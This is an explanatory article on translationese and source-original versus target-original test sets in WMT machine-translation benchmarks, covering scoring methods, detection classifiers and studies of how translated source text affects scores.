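# Translationese, reference bias and source-original test sets in machine-translation benchmarks

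## What a translation benchmark score is meant to measure

Machine translation is the automatic conversion of text from one human language into another. Researchers compare systems by running them on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of texts and a fixed way of scoring the translations. The main public benchmarks come from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which started as a workshop in 2006. Each year the organisers release texts that the systems have not seen, and research groups and companies send back translations. The organisers then publish scores and a ranking.

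Readers usually take a benchmark score as a measure of how well a system translates, but it also depends on how the organisers built the test set, especially on the language each sentence was first written in. A Chinese-to-English test set can include both Chinese sentences written by a Beijing reporter and others translated from an English news story. Translated text tends to differ from text originally written in the same language. Researchers call these differences translationese, and they can raise or lower a score even when the system's ability stays the same.

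### The parts of a benchmark

In a translation benchmark, a system translates a source text to produce an output. Most benchmarks also include a reference, a human translation of the same source text used as a standard of comparison. A reference is only one of many acceptable translations, and it is not always the best one available. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that the human references reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. WMT (2026) planned to provide no human reference for many language pairs in its next round.

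The score itself comes from an automatic metric or from human raters. The oldest metric still in wide use is BLEU, which researchers at IBM published in 2002. It measures how many of the output's word sequences, from single words to runs of four, also occur in the reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word sequences that appear in the reference, and BP is a penalty that falls below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "The central bank raised interest rates on Thursday" and a system produces "On Thursday the central bank lifted interest rates", which is also correct. Seven of the output's eight words match, as do four of its seven two-word sequences and one of its six three-word sequences, but no four-word sequence matches, so the formula gives zero. In practice researchers add up the matches over a whole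 test set before they apply the formula, which avoids such zeros, but the correct paraphrase still lowers the overall score.

Trained metrics such as COMET and MetricX are neural models trained on past human ratings to predict the score a person would give a new translation. They can give credit to a paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. Some versions are reference-free, using only the source text and the translation. Researchers also prompt general-purpose language models to score translations.

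In direct assessment (DA), one of several protocols for human rating, a person rates one translation at a time on a scale from 0 to 100. *The Effect of Translationese in Machine Translation Test Sets* (Zhang and Toral, 2019) describes the version that WMT ran with crowd workers, in which the rater compares the output with the reference without seeing the source text, and so need not be bilingual. Since some raters are stricter than others, the organisers convert each raw score x into z = (x − m) / s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that rater's own scores, and then average by system. WMT groups systems whose scores do not differ significantly into a cluster, and they share a place in the ranking.

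In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator, usually a professional translator, marks each faulty stretch of text and records the type and severity of the error. The score is the sum of the penalties, commonly one point for a minor error and five for a major one. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a cheaper mixture of MQM and DA. Annotators mark the faulty stretches and their severity but not the error types, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. In 2025, WMT used ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two.

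### Validity, confounds and two kinds of error

A translation benchmark score is valid when it rises and falls with translation quality and does not change with unrelated features of the test. An unrelated feature that does change the score is called a confound. Someone who looks only at the score cannot tell the effect of a confound from a difference in quality.

A confound can distort both the absolute scores and the ranking of systems. A system's score can be written as q + b, where q is the score its quality deserves and b is what the confound adds. If b is the same for every system, the absolute scores are wrong but the ranking is still right. For example, if two systems deserve 70 and 68 and the confound adds five points to each, the published scores are 75 and 73. If it adds five points to the first system and eight to the second, the published scores are 75 and 76, and the ranking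 is wrong too.

A confound that raises every machine system's score equally still matters, because people compare scores across years and languages, and compare machines with human translators. If it adds five points to every machine translation and none to the human one, the machines keep their order, but a machine can rank above a human translator as a result.

The rating protocol determines which of these errors anyone can detect. Before direct assessment became WMT's official protocol in 2017, raters ordered translations from best to worst. Bojar, Buck and colleagues (2014), in *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation*, showed each rater five outputs for a source sentence and converted the resulting order into ten pairwise comparisons, without recording how much better one output was than another. Because these judgments contain no absolute scores, they could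 not be used to detect that a whole set of sentences was scoring too high. This is why Graham, Haddow and Koehn (2019), in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation*, limited their study of human scores to the 2017 and 2018 rounds. They found that nearly every system scored higher on sentences whose source text was itself a translation, but the human rankings mostly stayed the same.

The metric can also introduce confounds. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that generate many candidate translations and use an automatic quality estimate to choose among them. Such systems are in effect optimised for something close to the metric itself. Kocmi and colleagues report that one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, placed first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human annotators rated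 it considerably below the best systems.

### Natural and translated text on either side

Each test item pairs a source-language text with a target-language text, and either text may be natural or translated. That gives four combinations, shown here for Chinese-to-English translation.

| Chinese side (source) | English side (target) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Translated | A Beijing newspaper prints a story in Chinese, and a translator puts it into English. |
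| Translated | Natural | A London newspaper prints a story in English, and a translator puts it into Chinese. The system has to turn the Chinese back into English. |
| Translated | Translated | A Prague newspaper prints a story in Czech, and translators put it into both Chinese and English. |
| Natural | Natural | A Chinese reporter and an English reporter, working separately, each write that the central bank raised rates on Thursday. |

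A sentence pair is source-original if its source text is not a translation, and target-original if its target text was written first. Graham and colleagues call these pairs "forward" and "reverse", and Zhang and Toral label them ORG and TRS. In a target-original pair, the text used as the reference is original writing, such as a London newspaper's own English, and the source text is the translation.

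Most existing parallel text consists of source-original and target-original pairs, according to *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (Riley, Caswell and colleagues, 2019). Both sides of a pair can also be translations, when someone translates a document into several languages and a researcher pairs two of the translations.

The most attractive test would pair natural source text with natural target text, so that the system translates what people really write and is compared with what people really write in the other language. But a translator who starts from a natural source text produces a translated target text by definition. To get natural text on both sides, two writers would have to work independently and still say the same thing sentence by sentence, which reporters covering the same event almost never do. If the English reporter gives the size of an interest-rate rise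 and the Chinese reporter does not, a faithful translation of the Chinese will look incomplete next to the English. Riley and colleagues concluded that it was unclear how anyone could produce such test data at high quality.

### How WMT built its test sets from 2014 to 2018

Up to 2013, WMT's main test set was multilingual. The organisers took about 500 sentences from each of six languages and had every sentence translated into the other five, so they could test any pair among the six, including pairs that were not in the competition. A French-to-English test therefore held about 500 sentences first written in French, 500 first written in English and some 2,000 from the other four languages, for which both the French and the English were translations. People in the field had asked whether a sentence first written in Czech was a good test of translation from French, and the 2014 organisers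 changed the method.

From then on they combined about 1,500 sentences written in English and translated into the other language with another 1,500 written in the other language and translated into English. Professional translators worked directly between the two languages. *Findings of the 2018 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT18)* (Bojar, Federmann and colleagues, 2018) describes the same procedure for the last year of this design, with about 3,000 sentences for most language pairs and 2,000 for Estonian, which was new.

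The joined set was attractive because it cost less. Testing English-to-German and German-to-English on 3,000 source-original sentences each would require 6,000 human translations. The joined set requires only 3,000, because the organisers can swap its two sides to test the other direction.

The 2017 Chinese-English set shows how this affects the contents of a test. WMT's *Shared Task* (2017), the web page for that year's competition, specified equal samples from online newspapers of August 2016. Of the 2,001 sentence pairs in the finished set, Zhang and Toral counted 1,000 originally written in Chinese and 1,001 originally written in English, with translators supplying the other half of each pair. Systems in the Chinese-to-English contest translated all 2,001 Chinese sentences. For the first 1,000, they translated natural Chinese, and raters or metrics compared their output with a translator's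 English. For the other 1,001, they translated a translator's Chinese, and raters or metrics compared their output with a journalist's original English.

In the English-to-Chinese contest, the same 1,001 pairs were source-original and the other 1,000 were target-original. Whether a pair is source-original therefore depends on the direction of translation, and a set that is half target-original in one direction is also half target-original in the other. The published scores averaged over both halves, but the test files labelled each document's original language, and researchers later used these labels to score the halves separately. WMT has since changed its rule, and in 2025 every source text was natural.

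### Three questions about the design

The translated source texts in the half-and-half sets may be easier for a system to translate than text written by journalists, because translators tend to simplify and to spell things out. They also make the test less like ordinary use since, as Graham and colleagues point out, people seldom need to translate a text back into its original language.

A translated reference may also lead a metric to favour the wrong output. In the source-original half, the reference is a translation and may have a translation's habits of wording. Bojar, Federmann and colleagues record in a footnote that translators for the 2018 Czech and German sets were "aiming for literal translation where possible". A metric that counts shared words will then favour output with the same habits. Riley and colleagues built an English-to-French system that they could steer towards either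 translation-like or natural output. On source-original sentences, the translation-like output got the higher BLEU score, although raters on average found the natural output more fluent.

It is less clear whether the two halves can serve as separate measures, because they differ in more than the direction of translation. A researcher might take a system's score on the target-original half as a measure of fluency, which is how well the output reads in the target language, since only that half has natural text on the target side. The score on the source-original half would then measure adequacy, which is how fully the output conveys the meaning of the source text. But in the 2018 Turkish-English set, the Turkish stories came from three newspapers and the English ones from 22 outlets. For the 2017 Chinese-English set, *Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) reports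 that sentences that began in Chinese averaged about 26 words on the Chinese side, against 22 for those that began in English. In the sample of 49 documents given to raters, the Chinese stories averaged about seven sentences and the English ones more than 25. Any of these differences, or several at once, could cause a gap between a system's scores on the two halves.

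## Translationese: what it is and how it is detected

Translationese occurs even in translations that are accurate and read well. Most of it consists of small shifts in frequency. Translators into English, for instance, use "therefore" more often and "he" less often than people who write in English from scratch. Few readers would notice this on a single page, but a program that counts such words over a few thousand words of text can tell translations from original writing with high accuracy.

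### Where the term comes from

Gellerstam (1986) named the phenomenon in *Translationese in Swedish novels translated from English*. Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026), in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation*, retell one of his examples. English writers often attach an adjective to an empty noun, as in "a silly thing happened", while Swedish writers normally prefer a pronoun, as in *något fånigt hände* ("something silly happened"). Translators from English often copy the English pattern and write *en fånig sak hände*. This conveys the right meaning, but such constructions are more common in translated Swedish than in original Swedish.

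Later scholars disagreed about where these differences come from. In 1993 Mona Baker emphasised effects of translation that should appear whatever the source language. In 1995 Gideon Toury emphasised the marks that a particular source language leaves. On Toury's view, English translated from French and English translated from Finnish are something like two dialects. Koppel and Ordan (2011), in *Translationese and Its Dialects*, tested both ideas on the same texts and found evidence for each.

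"Translationese" has two senses. Tirkkonen-Condit (2002), in *Translationese – a myth or an empirical fact?*, noted its pejorative connotation, and some researchers still reserve it for stiff, overly literal wording. Amponsah-Kaakyire, Pylypenko and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Translationese*, use it neutrally for any systematic difference between translated and original text. The neutral sense suits the study of benchmarks better, because a difference too slight to bother a reader can still change a score.

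### Four tendencies, and where they conflict

Researchers usually sort the features of translationese into four categories. The first three examples below are invented, with the source given in English, and the last is Gellerstam's.

| Tendency | What the translator does | Source text | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplification | Uses plainer or less varied language | The bank "lifted" rates in March, "hiked" them in June and "nudged them up" in September. | The bank "raised" rates in March, June and September. |
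| Explicitation | Spells out what the source leaves to the reader | Rates rose. House sales fell. | Rates rose. House sales therefore fell. |
| Normalisation | Smooths out oddities to fit the usual patterns of the target language | "The water, it just, gone." | "The water suddenly disappeared." |
| Interference | Carries over a pattern of the source language | a silly thing happened | *en fånig sak hände* |

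Normalisation makes a translation more typical of the target language than the source was of its own, while interference makes it less typical. Both can occur in one document, for example when a translator tidies up a witness's broken speech but keeps the English noun phrase in the next sentence. Simplification and explicitation can also conflict, since spelling things out usually adds words.

As a result, unusually low use of a feature can be a sign of translation from one language, while unusually high use of it can be a sign of translation from another. Koppel and Ordan found that "me" made up about 0.15% of the words in original English speeches, 0.03% in English translated from Finnish and 0.20% in English translated from German.

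A feature can also be hard to assign to one tendency. In the same speeches, translators used fewer pronouns and used "the" more often. They may have replaced "he" with "the man" to make the reference explicit or to simplify the sentence, and the counts fit either explanation.

Volansky, Ordan and Wintner (2015), in *On the Features of Translationese*, turned the hypotheses into sets of measurable features and tested how well each set distinguished translated from original text. Some sets worked well and others did no better than chance, so the authors concluded that some supposed universals needed rethinking.

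One common measure of simplification is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by the total. Translated text tends to have a lower ratio, but the ratio also falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat, so comparisons need samples of similar length. The differences can also be very small. *Translationese-index* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a ratio of 0.734 for deliberately literal Chinese translations and 0.739 for idiomatic translations of the same passages.

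### How a classifier detects translated text

To detect translationese, researchers train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. They collect translated and original texts in the same language and turn each text into a list of measurements, and the program learns a weight for each measurement. They then test it on texts it has not seen.

Baroni and Bernardini (2006), in *A new approach to the study of translationese*, trained a classifier to distinguish translated from original Italian text using combinations of lexical and syntactic features. It was right 86.7% of the time. Ten people, five of them professional translators, did considerably worse on average at the same task.

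Koppel and Ordan used European Parliament speeches, some given in English and others translated into English from Finnish, French, German, Italian or Spanish. They divided these into 1,000 original and 1,000 translated chunks of about 2,000 words each. Their classifier used only the counts of 300 function words, which are grammatical words such as "of", "the" and "therefore". With translations from all five languages mixed together, it correctly labelled 96.7% of chunks as original or translated, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate test, it identified the source language of 92.7% of translated chunks, compared with 20% for guessing.

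They also trained a classifier on translations from one source language and tested it on translations from another.

| Source languages in training and testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The same language | 95.0–98.3% |
| Two different Romance languages | 84.5–91.5% |
| German and a Romance language | 68.5–83.3% |
| Finnish and any other language | 56.0–62.3%, with one exception at 80.8% |

The classifier's accuracy falls as the distance between the languages grows, but it stays above 50%. It would stay near 97% in every row if translationese were the same everywhere, and it would drop to 50% on an unrelated language if translationese consisted only of interference. When Koppel and Ordan kept only the 20 function words that best separated translated from original English in general, accuracy with Finnish rose above 80%.

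### Translationese, errors and awkward style

A translation error gets the meaning wrong or breaks a rule of the target language. Translationese can cause errors, as when the translation system OPUS-MT turned "I had an old bone to pick with you" into Swedish for "I had an old bone to choose with you". But it can also occur without an error, as in *En fånig sak hände*, and some errors, such as leaving out a sentence, have nothing to do with translationese. Liu and colleagues made a similar distinction when they told annotators to count only mistakes of meaning caused by overly literal translation.

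Awkward style is also distinct from translationese. Liu and colleagues point out that people write clumsy sentences in their own language and that a translation can read like original writing.

The parliamentary speeches are a good test of the neutral definition because professionals produce the official proceedings, and using "therefore" a few times in a speech is not an error. Yet "therefore" was nearly twice as frequent in the translated speeches as in the original ones, "he" was less than half as frequent, and with 300 such counts the classifier was almost always right. People do not seem to notice the difference. When Tirkkonen-Condit asked readers to pick out translations, they could not readily do so, and they tended to take a text for an original, sometimes wrongly, if it contained many words and constructions peculiar to the target language.

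A fluent and correct translation can therefore be full of translationese in the neutral sense, which is a matter of how often certain features occur across a stretch of text. Translationese is much harder to detect in single sentences. Kunilovskaya (2026), in *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty*, trained classifiers on grammatical and other structural features of English and German parliamentary text. On whole speeches, the classifiers scored between 74 and 84 on F1, a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores about 50. On segments averaging 20 to 28 words, about the length of a sentence in a translation test set, they scored between 56 and 61. It is usually impossible to tell with confidence that a single test sentence was translated, though the effect over a thousand such sentences may be large.

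Correcting the errors in a translation does not remove its translationese. Kunilovskaya considers translationese largely independent of quality, and argues that a text with none might be closer to an adaptation, in which the writer is free to add, drop or reshape content.

### Could classifiers be picking up the topic?

High accuracy does not prove that a classifier has found translationese. Speeches translated from Finnish probably mention Finland more often than speeches first given in English, so a classifier given every word could learn to rely on "Helsinki". Hans van Halteren's 2008 study of the same parliament included content words, and he noted that many of the most telling differences reflected the speakers' topics. Some reflected custom, such as the frequent "ladies and gentlemen" in translated speeches.

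Koppel and Ordan limited this risk by taking both kinds of text from the same setting and period, and by using function words, which reveal little about the subject. Kunilovskaya also used structural features, and kept all segments of a speech in either the training or the test data, so that the classifier was never tested on a speech it had been trained on. In a side experiment, neural classifiers with access to the full text reached over 96% accuracy on whole documents, but Kunilovskaya preferred the weaker structural classifiers because the neural ones may rely on signals unrelated to translation.

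Another control is to change the topic or genre between training and testing. Koppel and Ordan added newspaper articles translated from Greek, Hebrew and Korean and still found that a classifier could separate translated from original English. Avner, Ordan and Wintner report in *Identifying Translationese at the Word and Sub-word Level* that some of their classifiers for Hebrew also worked well on domains they were not trained on.

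These controls make it unlikely that topic explains the whole effect, but they do less to rule out differences between speakers. Original English speeches come from members who chose to speak English, while translated ones come mostly from members of other nationalities, who may have different habits of speech. Kunilovskaya lists individual speaking style among the factors her analysis did not model.

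### Measuring the degree of translationese

Liu and colleagues designed the Translationese-index, or T-index, to measure how strongly an individual translation shows translationese, which a classifier's label of "translated" does not indicate. The index compares different translations of the same source text, so they have the same topic.

They had large language models translate English passages into Chinese twice. One prompt demanded a translation faithful to the original with no concessions to Chinese usage. The other asked for idiomatic Chinese. For a passage from *Oliver Twist* in which a boy and a man are fighting, the literal version keeps Dickens's "the former" and the idiomatic version says "the boy". The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of a small language model, one on the literal translations and one on the idiomatic ones. For a source text x and a translation y, the index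 is

T-index(y | x) = log P_lit(y | x) − log P_idiom(y | x)

where P_lit is the probability that the copy trained on literal translations assigns to y, and P_idiom is the probability from the other copy. If the literal copy finds the translation ten times as probable, the index is log 10, or about 2.3. A negative value means that the translation looks more like the idiomatic ones.

The subtraction is meant to remove the effects of genre and of the translator. A model trained on Dickens will assign a low probability to a blog post in any style, but the mismatch in genre should lower both probabilities by about the same amount. When the researchers checked this, the effect of genre cancelled out, but the effect of the translator cancelled only in part.

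With training data from *Oliver Twist* alone, the index separated literal from idiomatic Chinese translations with 95.8% accuracy on unseen passages of the novel and 95.2% on modern American news, magazines, blogs and web pages. A conventional neural classifier's accuracy fell from 95.0% on the novel to 82.1% on the modern texts. The comparison slightly favors the index because the researchers chose its best cut-off on each test set. Accuracy was 79.0% on translations into German and 82.3% on translations into French.

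The harder test used ordinary translations from seven systems, produced without instructions about style. More than 30 translation students rated 150 of them for translationese from 0 to 5, and the best version of the index had a correlation of 0.42 with their average ratings. The researchers also asked five annotators which of two translations had more translationese. The same version of the index agreed with the majority in 84.6% of the pairs where all five annotators agreed, but in only 57.8% of the pairs where they split three to two.

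The index correlates only weakly with metrics such as BLEU and COMET, which suggests that it measures something they don't. But it may not measure translationese alone. The prompt for idiomatic translations also included an instruction that the model need not be strictly faithful to the source, so the index could partly reflect how freely a text was translated.

### Machine translation and post-edited text

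Machine translation has its own form of translationese. According to Kunz and colleagues, Eva Vanmassenhove and colleagues found in 2021 that translation systems simplify language and lose variety in vocabulary and word forms. The loss was smaller in systems built on the Transformer, the neural design behind today's language models, than in older ones. Large language models produce more varied text than specialised translation systems, but other researchers found in 2025 that a classifier could still distinguish the models' translations from human writing almost perfectly.

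Kunz and colleagues compared the two generations on 600 lines of English film and television subtitles. They had OPUS-MT, a specialised system, and GPT-5, a language model from 2025, translate the lines into Swedish, and a native speaker wrote a more idiomatic alternative for each. The type-token ratio was 33.0% for OPUS-MT, 34.8% for GPT-5 and 35.0% for the human alternatives. OPUS-MT translated "It's got good bones", said of a house, literally. GPT-5 wrote the Swedish for "it has good basic prerequisites", which has the right sense but loses the idiom. The annotators judged GPT-5's version as acceptable as the human one in about 40% of cases and better in 6%. The researchers had picked lines that OPUS-MT translated badly, so these figures do not show how common translationese is in either system's output overall.

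Post-edited text is machine translation that a person has corrected, so it falls between human and machine translation. Amponsah-Kaakyire and colleagues count post-editing among the processes that result in translationese. Editors correct errors but have little reason to rewrite a sentence that is merely literal, so much of the machine's wording survives. A benchmark reference made this way can therefore have features of machine translation as well as human translation.

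### Why translators and language models produce it

Kunilovskaya tested the idea that translationese is a sensible response to a difficult task, because a translator under strain may put conveying the content ahead of natural wording. She took English and German speeches from the European Parliament, with their written translations and simultaneous interpretations, and scored each segment for translationese by the classifier's probability that it was translated. She then tried to predict that score from 22 measures of difficulty, some describing the source text and others the transfer between languages.

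One of the strongest predictors was the uncertainty, or entropy, of the possible translations of a word:

H(T | S) = −Σ P(t | S) log₂ P(t | S)

Here P(t | S) is the share of cases in which translators render the source word S as t, and the sum runs over all translations of S. The entropy is 0 for a word that translators always render the same way and 2 for a word with four equally common translations.

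Difficulty explained between 6% and 21% of the variation in the translationese score. The link was strongest in written translation from English into German, and no model explained more than 10% from German into English. Complex source sentences went with more translationese in written translation but less in interpreting. Kunilovskaya suggests that interpreters have no time to reproduce a complicated structure, so they recast it in a simpler, more natural form. Difficulty is thus one cause among several, but its true share is hard to estimate because the classifier is only modestly accurate on short segments, which makes the score noisy.

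Fatigue can't explain translationese in language models, which are trained on vast amounts of natural text. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of it to the translations used to fine-tune the models. Using the word in its narrower sense, they asked three expert translators to mark unnatural, overly literal passages in the output of models such as GPT-4 and Mistral-7B, which are now several generations old. On average, 45% of English-to-Chinese documents and 51% of German-to-English ones had more than a fifth of their text marked.

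The translators then marked up a sample of fine-tuning data for ALMA, a family of translation models. By the same threshold, 40% of the English-Chinese examples and 34% of the German-English ones were heavily marked. Much of this data was old WMT test sets and their human references, so translationese in benchmark references can pass into systems trained on them.

To test this explanation, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 polish the references, then fine-tuned two smaller models on them. The translators ranked these models' output as the most natural, with an average rank of 1.4 for English to Chinese, against 2.3 for ordinary fine-tuning, and scores from a reference-free metric did not fall. Replacing the references with GPT-4's own translations did not make the output consistently more natural. Models also did better at revising than at translating. Polishing its own translations cut GPT-4's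 share of heavily marked documents from 43% to 25%, while a prompt that asked for natural style from the start did not reliably help.

Access to the source text seems to be part of the cause. Kunz and colleagues compared the probabilities that 16 language models assigned to OPUS-MT's Swedish sentences and to human alternatives. The models assigned a higher probability to the human sentence in 46% to 58% of cases when given only the Swedish, and in 32% to 49% when the prompt included the English sentence and asked for a translation.

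## Whether translated source text makes a test easier

In 2018, half the sentences in WMT's test sets were target-original, meaning that their source text was itself a translation. Toral and colleagues argued that year that machines translate such sentences more easily than natural text, so a test that includes them makes a machine look better than it is. WMT dropped them from its news test the next year, and researchers still repeat the claim. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), a study of small language models, mentions as background that translated test sets tend to be easier than native ones.

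The argument has five steps:

1. Translated text is simpler and more explicit than natural text in the same language.
2. Simpler and more explicit text is easier for a machine to translate.
3. Target-original sentences therefore raise a system's score.
4. People rarely ask a system to translate a text back into the language it was first written in.
5. A score that includes target-original sentences therefore overstates how well the system would do in ordinary use.

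Human evaluation scores are higher on target-original sentences, but it is harder to show that the translated source text is the reason, because the source-original and target-original halves of a test set contain different stories.

The claim that people ordinarily use machine translation on original text, which Graham and colleagues also make, has had the least scrutiny. It is plausible, but people also submit text that is itself a translation. For example, a reader may want a German version of an English press release that was first written in Czech. If translated text is easier to translate, some ordinary input is easier too.

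### Is translated text simpler, and is simpler text easier?

Toral and colleagues tested the claim about simplicity on the 2017 Chinese-English set. The Chinese-original half contained more words, so they cut it to 840 sentences, leaving about 22,270 words in each half. The type-token ratio was 0.193 for the original Chinese and 0.171 for the Chinese translated from English. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) also reports that the translated half of this set had less varied vocabulary.

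Story length could also explain part of the difference. The English stories in the set tended to be much longer than the Chinese ones, so the translated half probably contained fewer stories. Words repeat within a story, so a sample drawn from fewer stories will have a lower ratio, translated or not.

For *Original or Translated?*, Ni, Jin and colleagues (2022) collected a larger body of text, made up of European Parliament speeches in five language pairs with records of which language each speaker had used. In nine of ten comparisons, the translated speeches had a smaller vocabulary than an equal number of samples originally given in the same language. The translations were also wordier. English translations of German speeches had 1.13 words for each German word, while speeches given in English had only 1.04 words for each word of their German translations.

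A text's simplicity only weakly predicts how well a machine will translate it. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) defines a text's difficulty for a given system as the quality score of that system's translation. Its experiments used human ratings of WMT 2024 systems in 11 language directions to measure how well simple features of the source text predicted which texts each system would translate badly. The measure was Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.

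Text length reached 0.12, syntactic complexity 0.08 and word rarity −0.04. Even the best possible predictor that gives each text one difficulty score for all systems and target languages would reach only 0.22. Most of what makes a text hard therefore depends on the system and the target language.

A link that is weak in single texts can still add up over a thousand sentences. But explicitation may make a test harder, since it lengthens sentences and longer texts were slightly harder. Determining the size of the effect, and even its direction, requires looking at the scores themselves.

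### Human scores on the two halves

Zhang and Toral used WMT's original-language labels to recompute the direct assessment (DA) scores for 2016 to 2018. Their data covered 17 translation directions, all to or from English, and 34 contests, counting each direction in each year separately. For each contest, they compared the score of the top-ranked system on the full set with that of the top-ranked system on each half, which could be three different systems.

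The leading score was lower on the source-original half than on the full set in all 34 contests. On the target-original half, it was higher than on the full set in 33 contests and the same in one. English to Turkish in 2017 had the largest gap, with leading scores of 53.4 on the full set, 40.0 on the source-original half and 65.2 on the target-original half. Russian to English in 2018 had the smallest, with scores of 81.0, 80.9 and 81.0.

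The Turkish figure is less reliable than it looks, because raters made only 2,219 assessments of the eight systems in that contest, or about 280 per system before the split. The Chinese-to-English contest of the same year had 38,736 assessments of 16 systems. The second-largest gap, 22.9 points for English to Latvian in 2017, is based on about 400 assessments per system.

For every system entered in 2017 and 2018, not only the leaders, Graham and colleagues subtracted the average DA score on the source-original half from the average on the target-original half. Of 302 entries, 296 scored higher on the target-original half. The first two columns of figures give the mean gap for each direction, and the last gives the average of the two.

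| Language paired with English | Gap when translating into English | Gap when translating out of English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 3.56 | 8.43 | 6.0 |
| Czech | 5.21 | 12.67 | 8.9 |
| Estonian | 7.03 | 6.21 | 6.6 |
| Finnish | 4.48 | 9.47 | 7.0 |
| German | 7.73 | 6.53 | 7.1 |
| Latvian | 3.17 | 18.04 | 10.6 |
| Russian | 1.65 | 13.28 | 7.5 |
| Turkish | 5.25 | 11.38 | 8.3 |

Strict or lenient raters cannot explain these gaps. WMT shuffled the sentences so that each rater saw nearly equal shares of both halves.

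### Could the stories explain the gap?

Graham and colleagues recognised that the halves might differ in more than direction, for example if one had a harder topic. They argued that the comparison was still sufficiently valid because both halves were random selections of news articles. But random selection does not remove differences between the countries' newspapers. Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that the French stories in WMT's sets cover matters of local interest, such as elections in Quebec, while the English stories mostly cover American or international news.

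They also tested whether topic or style made the halves different. They trained one language model on English news and another on French news machine-translated into English. They then took the human French translations of the test set's English stories and had a machine translate them back into English. The result had the topics of English news and the style of translated text. The model trained on translations should have predicted this text better than the other model if style mattered more than topic, and worse if topic mattered more.

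The two models had similar perplexities, 99.7 and 98.0 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text). Bogoychev and Sennrich concluded that topic and translationese both have an effect and that these effects roughly cancel out.

WMT uses each test set in both directions, which provides another check. Suppose that a target-original sentence scores d points higher because of its direction, and that English stories score e points higher than the other language's stories whichever way a system translates them. When a system translates into English, the target-original half is the English stories, so it scores d + e points higher than the source-original half. When a system translates out of English, the target-original half is the other language's stories, so the gap is d − e. The average of the two gaps is d.

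If the stories alone explained the gaps, d would be zero and the two gaps for each language would have opposite signs. All 16 gaps are positive. The averages in the table range from 6.0 to 10.6 points, while the separate gaps vary much more. The calculation is rough because it assumes that direction has the same effect both ways, and because different systems and raters took part in each direction. Even so, topic or outlet alone is unlikely to explain the higher scores.

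But d reflects everything that differs with translation direction, including the reference. Raters in these contests saw a natural reference only in the target-original half, which may have affected how they judged the outputs.

One small study found no clear sign that target-original sentences are easier to translate. Bogoychev and Sennrich had four native English speakers rate three French-to-English systems from 1 to 5 on 1,008 sentences, half source-original and half target-original. For adequacy, judged against the reference, the systems scored 4.18, 4.15 and 4.10 on the source-original sentences and 4.05, 4.14 and 3.98 on the target-original ones. Fluency was 0.05 to 0.10 points higher on the target-original sentences. The raters agreed poorly with one another, and the larger studies did not include French-English, so the result casts some doubt on how general the gap is but is not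 strong evidence against it.

### The same sentences with a translated source

The cleanest test keeps the content fixed and varies only whether the source text is natural or translated. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019) ran such a test in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* because, in their view, Graham and colleagues had not controlled for content. For each of four translation directions, professional translators put 500 source-original sentences into the target language and then back into the source language. This gave a natural and a translated version of each source sentence.

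They then ran the same systems on both versions. Professional translators read each source sentence and rated the output from 1 to 100 without seeing a reference translation, and the researchers standardised the ratings. The table gives the average ratings for a baseline system trained only on parallel text. The last column gives its rating on the ordinary target-original sentences, which have different content.

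| Direction | Natural source | Same sentences, translated source | Target-original sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | −0.18 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| German to English | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| English to Russian | −0.66 | −0.17 | 0.06 |
| Russian to English | −0.37 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

The rating rose in all four directions when the source text was a translation. This rise accounts for most of the difference between the natural and target-original halves. For English to Russian, the baseline's rating rose by 0.49 points, out of a 0.72-point difference between the halves. For Russian to English, it rose by 0.32 out of 0.35.

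This is the best evidence that translated source text is easier, though the experiment may overstate the effect. Its translated source text had been through two rounds of translation, while ordinary target-original source text has been through one. If the first translator replaced a difficult idiom with a plain phrase, the second translator had no idiom to restore. Edunov and colleagues also found that BLEU rose by between 6 and 12 points for the baseline, but the translators produced the new source text from the same reference that BLEU used for scoring, so its wording is probably closer to that reference.

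### The role of training data

A system might also do better on target-original sentences because they resemble its training data. To test this on their parliamentary speech data, Ni and colleagues trained systems on a fixed number of sentence pairs, varied the share that were source-original, and measured BLEU separately on source-original and target-original test sentences.

| Share of training pairs that were source-original | German to English, source-original test | German to English, target-original test | English to German, source-original test | English to German, target-original test |
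|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.7 | 35.9 | 21.2 | 26.3 |
| 50% | 30.9 | 34.5 | 27.3 | 24.7 |
| 100% | 31.3 | 27.1 | 28.9 | 20.3 |

For German to English, the target-original test looked 11 points easier when systems were trained only on target-original pairs, and four points harder when they were trained only on source-original pairs. The pattern was similar in other language pairs and when the researchers tested the systems on WMT's 2014 news instead of speeches. Ni and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores on both halves of the test set, along with the direction of the training data if known.

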